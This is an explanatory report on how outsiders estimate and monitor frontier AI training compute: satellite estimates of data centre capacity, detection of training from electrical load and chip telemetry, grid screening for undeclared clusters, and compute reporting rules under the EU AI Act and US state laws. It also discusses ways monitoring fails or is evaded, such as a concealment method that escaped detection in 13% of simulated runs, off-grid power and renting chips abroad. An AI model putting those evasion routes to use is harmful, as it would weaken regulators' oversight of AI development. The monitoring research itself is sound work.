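IT power is the peak demand of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity, and the default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

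A permit for Google's data centre in Omaha provides a check on the model's cooling estimates. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, from which the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The next step is from power to chips:

chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

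H100-equivalents = chips × 8-bit speed per chip ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s

The power per chip includes its share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment. A site with 100 MW of IT power has about 121,000 H100-equivalents if it uses Nvidia GB200s, which need about 2,090 W each and count as 2.53 H100s, but about 69,000 if it uses H100s, which need 1,453 W each. When researchers do not know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was probably buying a quarter earlier.

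### Errors and coverage

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A factor of 1.4 is about three and a half months of growth at the recent rate for the largest sites. A threefold error in training compute equals eight months of growth, so outsiders probably know the size of a site better than the size of the training run inside it. But Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model using some of the same reference data it uses to measure the errors, so its estimates could be less accurate at new sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that there was no public baseline assessment of the method's benefits and limitations before its own two case studies.

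Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its formula for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious outdoor cooling fans. Using several sources helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

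In November 2025, the database covered 13 US sites with about 15% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Because the share of global compute in the database tripled in about a year, adding up the capacity of all listed sites would greatly overstate growth. The record for the largest site should be more reliable, since Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first.

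### The largest sites

Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Epoch AI bases this on ten records, from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. When it simulated errors in the estimates and dates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1×. The highest IT power at any one site has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4× a year, in line with the trend for chips. The two trends agree partly because Epoch AI derives most of its capacity figures from power.

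The site with the most power may not have the most compute. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first for IT power, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had 946 MW but 1.11 million H100-equivalents, because its chips are more efficient.

An apparent record may also be revised later. Prometheus held the record in May, but in November it was not among the top five data centres for compute, even though the fifth had only 637,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres rarely shrink, so Epoch AI presumably lowered its estimate or changed which buildings it counts as part of the site.

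A monitor can use construction data to forecast the capacity of the largest data centres. At the growth rate of the past two years, a single site would need more than about 2 million H100-equivalents in December 2026 to exceed the 90% prediction interval, and no known site has that many. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. The capacity of the largest site will probably be almost flat for a year and then rise sharply, but the rise would only bring it back to trend.

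Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could plausibly set a size record and concluded that the record is unlikely to grow faster than the current trend through 2028. An extreme jump in the size of a single site would therefore have to come from an undiscovered site or from unusually fast construction.

### How much warning each sign gives

A typical gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Build times for the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Smaller sites can be much quicker. For example, xAI built a 140 MW site in 122 days. The table gives the approximate time between each sign and the date the chips could start training.

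| Sign | Usual warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term supply and financing deals | Two years or more | Plans change |
| Permits and land clearing | About two years for 1 GW | Four months for xAI's 140 MW |
| Finished roof | About five months | Cooling or power may arrive late |
| Supplier's revenue forecast | Three to nine months | Does not identify the site |
| Reported chip sales | Up to five months, sometimes none | Does not identify the use |

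Grok 3 is an example of a fast project. xAI opened Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100s in early September 2024 and released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. An observer would have had more than nine months' warning of the release if they noticed the project when work began, or five and a half months if they noticed it when the data centre opened. That may be enough time for a regulator to prepare, but not for grid planners.

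Forecasts based on construction tend to give dates that are too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Its figures for late November imply that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed that level and Abilene probably had, while Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta had not. Delays like these are more likely to cause false alarms than missed jumps.

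### How large a run the hardware allows

The size of the largest site gives a ceiling on single-site training compute. On its trends page, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation for nine months, about as long as the longest sensible run,

1.5 million × 989 TFLOP/s × 0.4 × 23.7 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is 28 times Grok 4's training compute and 14 times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. The table changes one assumption at a time.

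| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 28 |
| 1.11 million H100-equivalents | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 21 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 56 |
| 100 days | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 10 |

The second row uses the lower figure from Epoch AI's data centre database. The two figures date from the same month, and the higher one may include chips that are not yet running.

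There is room for a large jump over the last known record, but whether it would count as extreme depends on when the run finishes. A nine-month run that began in December 2026 would end in September 2027, when a trend of fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The ceiling run would be slightly behind that trend, and only about half a year ahead of the same trend starting from GPT-6 Astra.

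A run five times above the Grok 4 trend on that date would need almost 9 million H100-equivalents for nine months, or more than 4 million with 8-bit arithmetic. No known site will be that large by then, so a developer would have to combine several sites.

None of this makes such a run likely. SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2, and using the whole site for one run would leave no chips there for customers or experiments. Developers may also see little need for a run of this size, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

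### Why capacity is a loose guide to training

Most AI compute is outside the frontier laboratories. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives median estimates of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. Together, these five laboratories had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. The rest runs smaller developers' models, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI.

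These shares are uncertain because laboratories rent much of their compute or get it from parent companies. The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million based on power. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its rival's capacity at 1.4 GW.

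Laboratories also use much of their compute to serve users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, they used only about 5% of the company's total, or an average of 87,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images cannot show how a company divides its chips between training and inference, though electrical load may give some clues.

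A developer can also gain compute without any construction. Satellite images would have shown nothing unusual when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Chip sales may become a better guide to jumps in the leading laboratories' compute as those laboratories take a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI gives an example where two companies together start with 20% and grow their compute 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than total supply, so a jump in it would have to follow a jump in chip production. For now, a laboratory can expand its compute several times faster than the industry by outbidding other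 users.

A single site also does not always correspond to a single training cluster. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, so the largest site may contain several separate clusters. A training run can span several sites, too. Epoch AI considers clusters that connect distant campuses uncommon, but a developer that can make them work is not limited to the capacity of a single site.

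### What outsiders can see in China

Satellite images show data centre construction in China much as they do in the United States, but outsiders know less about the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to 170 MW of IT power in August 2026. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months after work began. Researchers could tell it was running from coloured fringes around the fans on its cooling towers, which appear when the fans spin because satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. For other buildings, they used parked cars and a local government notice of completion.

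Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2's total, but its IT power is 18% of Colossus 2's. Huawei's chips are less efficient, so a comparison based on power alone would overstate Horinger's compute by a factor of about two and a half. Epoch AI also has to infer the number of chips. For a building due in 2028, it multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the area.

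Estimates of a site's computing power depend heavily on which chip it is assumed to use. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* lists that site at 169 MW, almost the same as Horinger, but at only 32,000 H100-equivalents, on the assumption that it uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's data had listed 130,000 a month earlier. A fourfold revision would be enough to create or erase an apparent jump.

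At least one known site in China is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data centre "possibly" used by ByteDance has 123,000 H100-equivalents. News reports can also reveal future sites. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report of a roughly 1 GW site that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

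Chip production limits how large a jump in training compute China could make using its own hardware. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Imported chips could add to that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production records to estimate where chips end up.

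Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, where a satellite can measure a data centre but not identify its customers. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia has 473 MW of IT power, the fifth most in the world, and Epoch AI's June 2026 data listed no user for it.

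## Recognising training from electrical load

A data centre's electricity use can give a clue that it is training AI, because a training run makes thousands of chips work and wait at the same moments, so their power use rises and falls together. A satellite image can show how big the data centre is, but not what its chips are doing.

### Why training leaves a mark

In each step of an ordinary training run, every chip processes its share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. The exchange uses less power than the processing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle that other researchers built to study grid stability. In that model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, processing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. In the earlier worked example, where the chips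 and servers draw about 146 MW, the load would swing by more than 40 MW roughly once a second.

An analyst can split a power recording into its component frequencies. A training run then appears as a narrow peak near 1 Hz. Inference has no such peak, and its fluctuations spread over a broad band of frequencies, because the servers add and remove user requests at every step and new requests arrive at random times.

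The electrical load of a training run also drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and a single fault can slow the whole run. Overheating chips and congested network links can cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours.

### Following a drifting line

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large facility, so they simulated them. In each simulated data centre, one main job accounts for 90% of the peak computing load, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs make up the rest. The detector has to classify the main job as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

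The detector cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out:

contrast = ln(power at that frequency ÷ median power in the same frame)

It then looks for a path that picks one frequency in each frame and stays on bright spots without jumping around much:

score = average contrast along the path − (frequency steps moved ÷ number of frames)

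Each frequency step is 1/16 Hz. Moving by one step subtracts one unit of contrast from a path's score, so following the line improves the score only if the line is bright enough. With 23 frequencies and 36 frames there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and physicists use it to search for gravitational waves.

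Every recording has a best path, even a recording with no training in it. The detector therefore raises an alarm only when the score passes a threshold that 1% of the simulated inference recordings exceed. The threshold was about 0.91, and one inference recording shown in the paper scored 0.73.

The table compares the tracker with a simpler test that looks for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency. Drift is the standard deviation of the cycle's frequency.

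| Drift (Hz) | Runs detected by the tracker | Runs detected by the fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 23% |

The fixed-frequency test fails because a moving line spreads its power over many frequencies instead of making a sharp peak. A drift of 0.1 Hz is about a tenth of the cycle's frequency, well within what faults in real clusters can cause. Another standard test for fixed frequencies never detected more than 3% of runs. The tracker still found 96% at a drift of 1.5 Hz, the largest tested. A benchmark given the exact statistics of both kinds of load found every run, so a better detector could improve only slightly on the tracker, at least on simulated data.

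A fairly modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, the high and low parts of a 1 Hz cycle cancel out, and detection drops to 32%. Ordinary billing data are far too coarse. Parshall explains that a commercial meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually stores only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. Many newer meters could calculate power every second, but utilities would need better communication links to collect the results.

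### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, a site that never trains would set off about 2.9 alarms a day. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database would together produce nearly 250 a day, too many to investigate individually.

Counting alarms over a whole day makes it easier to tell whether a site is running training. A site with an ordinary training run would set off about 276 or more alarms a day, compared with about three false alarms at a site without training. If false alarms were independent of each other, a site without training would have ten or more on fewer than one day in 1,000.

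Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For each window it calculates p, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that score at least as high, and converts it into

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The test multiplies these values as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If there is no training, e averages 1, and the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever passing 1,000, however long the monitor watches. A middling window with p = 0.5 gives 0.71, which shrinks the product. A window that beats all 5,000 gives 35, and two of those in a row give about 1,250, so an obvious training run could trigger the alarm in ten minutes.

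This guarantee depends on the windows being independent. In the simulations, the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 training-free days, close to the target. A real site might have more, because a machine that produces a false signal in one window will often still be running in the next. The guarantee also requires one continuous test at each site. Restarting the test every day at all 86 sites could produce a false alarm about every 12 days on average.

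The most successful method of deliberate concealment in the simulations escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In small-scale training, this method needed 93% more compute than training without it to reach the same loss.

### Measuring closer to the chip

An inspector with access to individual chips can get more information. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports a test in which a current probe, clamped around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200, took ten million readings a second. The test produced 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55%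 of the time.

A single chip has no other chips to wait for, but its training can be recognised by a drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this stage, so the chip draws less power than during the rest of the step. Inference has no equivalent stage. The probe can also be slower, since accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 readings a second.

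The test was in some respects easier than real monitoring would be. It used only one chip, and each workload ran in a continuous loop. The inference recordings covered the stage in which a model processes a prompt, but not the stage in which it generates the answer token by token.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training from nine readings that chips report about themselves, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. When the researchers trained the classifier on one type of data centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy generally stayed above 90%, but it often fell below 50% when they trained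 it on consumer chips and tested it on data centre chips.

The operator's own software reports the built-in readings, so an outside inspector would need hardware that guarantees they are genuine. A cloud company can use the readings to check on its customers because it controls the machines.

| Method | Readings per second | Tested on | Result | What an outside inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
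| Meter for the whole facility (Kimpson and colleagues) | 2 or more | Simulated data centres | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms per five minutes | A secure meter on the supply |
| Probe at the chip's power supply (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy over three classes | Access to the servers |
| On-chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy over two classes | Tamper-proof chips |

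The percentages measure different things. Accuracy depends on the mix of workloads in the test, and training made up more than half the recordings in both chip-level studies. If a cloud company ran 1,000 jobs and only ten were training, the classifier, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, would flag about 30 non-training jobs along with the ten training jobs.

### Searching the grid for undeclared clusters

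All three methods need a known site to monitor. Parshall asks whether electricity data could also reveal undeclared clusters. The first case is a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the research institute MIRI would leave unregistered. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 average American households, so it would be very conspicuous on a home's meter.

A commercial building can easily use 26 kW. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. But most businesses use much less at night, and a cluster runs around the clock. The load factor measures this:

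load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster's is close to 1. In a set of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to investigate. This estimate is rough because most of the measured buildings belong to universities and public bodies. The screen needs only 15-minute or hourly data, which the smart meters at about 85% of commercial customers can already collect.

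A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible sites at random. The number of visits needed is

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

where N is the number of sites that could hold a cluster, S is the number of clusters in the run, g is the desired chance of finding at least one, and d is the chance that a visit to the right site succeeds. Parshall estimates that N is about 235,000 for 16-chip clusters, and wants a 95% chance of a find within two years.

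| Training compute (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The inspection burden shrinks as the run grows, because inspectors need to find only one of its clusters. This suits monitoring for extreme jumps, where the largest runs matter most. An undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be much harder to find, but it would be far below the current record.

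These visit counts are probably too low, because they assume that inspectors know how big the clusters are. If they didn't, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6,700 visits a year instead of 2,649. The counts also assume that the meter data reveal every cluster that makes up a large enough part of its customer's load. Parshall tried a very simple screen on real meters, which flagged any customer whose monthly energy use rose by 20% and stayed up for six months. It missed 17–26% of the clusters added to the data. Sending inspectors to cover those misses would nearly double the number of visits for 16-chip clusters.

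### The precedent in British Columbia

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year, an average of 97 MW. Parshall estimates from police records of the growers' lamps that each site used 20–32 kW for lighting, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and about 9,000 measurement points on its network, which let it compare the power entering each part of the network with the total on the customers' meters downstream. It reports that theft fell by more than 80%.

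The comparison across the network can explain little of the early part of that fall in theft, because theft had been declining since 2012 and BC Hydro began connecting the network devices to its theft detection system only in October 2014. Before then, it used smart meters and analysed individual customers and transformers.

The comparison also detects only unpaid electricity. An AI cluster that paid its bills would add the same amount to both sides, so the difference would stay at zero. In most of the cases Parshall collected, the hidden load was stolen power or a business running on a household account, so the utility had its own reason to investigate. It has no such reason to investigate a paying customer who uses power day and night, so a regulator would have to ask it to.

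### Real recordings, other loads and privacy

The biggest gap in the evidence for the facility meter is that nobody has tested the tracker on a real data centre. The training half of the simulation uses published measurements. The inference half was constructed for the paper and has not been checked against recordings. If real inference is more regular than assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. The paper recommends setting the threshold from recordings made at each site while no training is running.

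Parshall got closer to real conditions by adding the logged power use of three training jobs to recordings from two campus networks in California. The jobs had a cycle of 10 to 16 seconds, much slower than the one-second cycle in the simulations and outside the range the tracker searches. However, they ran on only 8 or 16 chips, and Parshall cites a measurement of a large H100 job whose power fluctuated mostly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The one-second assumption may therefore be reasonable for frontier runs, but a monitor should search a wider range.

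Parshall's detector found the jobs in every hour at some meters and missed them at others, depending on the wiring and on how much other load the meter carried. False alarms were also hard to control. On one of the networks, a textbook threshold, which assumes that background noise stays the same from hour to hour, should have given about 0.1 false-alarm hours in 120 but gave between 37 and 110. Thresholds learned from each meter's own history did much better, but in a few tests the background changed between weeks and false alarms rose to about ten times the target.

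Even if detectors met the target of one false alarm a day per feeder line, the 200,000 or so feeder lines in the United States would produce six million false alarms a month. For now, average load and load factor are much more practical for searching a whole country, and the training cycle is more useful at sites inspectors already know about.

Loads other than training can produce a similar cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including a repeating scientific calculation, a power controller and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Their classifiers labelled each as training at least 97% of the time. Processing large batches of documents with a finished model may look similar too. An alarm is therefore evidence of a regular cycle, and an inspector still has to find out what is causing it.

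The tracker looks only for training in which all the chips work in step, so it may miss more training runs as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs less constant communication between chips and may leave only a weak signal in the electrical load, or none.

Parshall's analysis also leaves out power from outside the grid. Some large AI sites run on their own gas turbines, and a utility's meters would not register that part of their load. A meter between the turbines and the computers would still measure it, if the operator allowed one.

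Monitoring electricity use raises privacy concerns for both households and companies. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use. According to court filings in a lawsuit over the practice, the cut-off was 2,800 kWh a month by 2023, an average of only 3.8 kW. A screen for AI clusters could set its cut-off about seven times higher and exclude homes. In the United States, commercial customers also have weaker legal protection against searches than households do. Monitoring could expose AI companies' trade secrets, since researchers have recovered the designs of neural networks from the magnetic fields around chips' power cables. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip, so companies may find it easier to accept.

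### From a signature to a size

The training cycle mainly helps a monitor of extreme jumps establish where and when a run is taking place. A meter could detect a run on its first day, three or four months before training ends if the run lasts 90 to 120 days, as several recent ones reportedly have. Construction gives earlier warning, but it cannot show that a run has begun.

An analyst cannot tell how large the run is from the line's strength alone, because the strength depends on both the number of chips and how far power falls during each exchange. To estimate the size, the analyst needs the site's average load and how long the line was present. Multiplying the two gives the energy, which the analyst can then convert to compute.

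Estimating computation from power draw works reasonably well if the operator is honest about the chips and number format, but much less well if an inspector has to allow for undeclared work on the same machines. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100 and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. From this they calculated that, in the worst case, a perfect power meter could fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared format over the same period.

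For a declared run at about 40% utilisation, the true total could therefore be nearly four times the declared figure, slightly worse than the threefold error in Epoch AI's most confident estimates. The calculation deliberately errs on the high side, because it combines the worst value of each unknown whether or not one machine could reach them all at once. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and make the other checks that Kimpson and colleagues consider, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.059, and the hidden part could add at most about 15% to the declared run.

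Monitoring a run that spans several sites requires a meter at each one and a way to work out which loads belong together. Parshall suggests looking for load changes that happen at the same time at different meters, since the parts of one run have to pause and exchange results. But nobody has yet recorded those pauses in power data, and unrelated loads on neighbouring meters change together about twice as often as chance would predict.

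## What developers and data centres must now report

Governments could remove much of the uncertainty in outside estimates of training compute by requiring developers to report it, and the EU's AI Act comes closest to doing so. California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which companies their AI safety laws cover, but do not require those companies to report it. Rules on electricity mostly apply to whole sites or companies, so the reported figures don't show how much individual training runs used.

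### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model trained with that much compute is as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, can argue that its model is not that capable.

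Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. A notice could therefore arrive before the run begins, when a power meter would have nothing to detect. The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. An estimate of the total compute would be enough, and evidence merely that the total will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP might be too.

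Annex XI of the Act requires providers to record the compute used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give these records to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, but do not have to publish them. Providers of some open models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

The energy figure may add little to the compute figure, because the Act lets developers estimate their energy use from compute if they don't know it. When they do, an authority can't use one figure to check the other. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for reporting training energy in megawatt-hours to two significant figures. A developer that rents its chips can enter "N/A" if its supplier withholds the information it needs.

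For a distilled model, the Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to train the original, larger model, but a law-firm summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), describes them as counting it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that this postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead, although the Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold.

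Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to Grok 4, the model with the largest training run in Epoch AI's data, because xAI released it in July 2025.

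### Three states with the same threshold

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past that threshold, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun.

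When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish and follow a safety framework. About every three months, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include figures for compute or energy use.

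New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a new state office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office can also adopt further reporting requirements that it decides would help safety and transparency, so it could probably require developers to report training compute without a new law.

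Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that disclosure statements start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. An auditor might therefore see a company's compute records, but the audit report doesn't have to include them.

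California's maximum penalty for breaking the main reporting duties is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models currently exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and cites projections that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws do not cover some models near the frontier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the laws do not require transparency reports for them.

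The three states also count compute differently from the EU. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws do not mention data generation, and without it the total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below their threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

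### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

The US government once planned to collect much of the information that a compute monitor needs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

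The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s, so it would have been just under the threshold at 16-bit precision and almost double the threshold at 8-bit.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that were doing such training or building such clusters, or planned to within six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

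The federal approach is now voluntary and focuses on testing finished models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June, an executive order called for a wider framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that companies may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered based on their capabilities, and the order sets no compute threshold.

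A legal briefing on Mondaq notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing but suggests companies may feel they have to take part because refusing could attract scrutiny. Leading developers agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework's text, so outsiders could not check whether it mentions compute.

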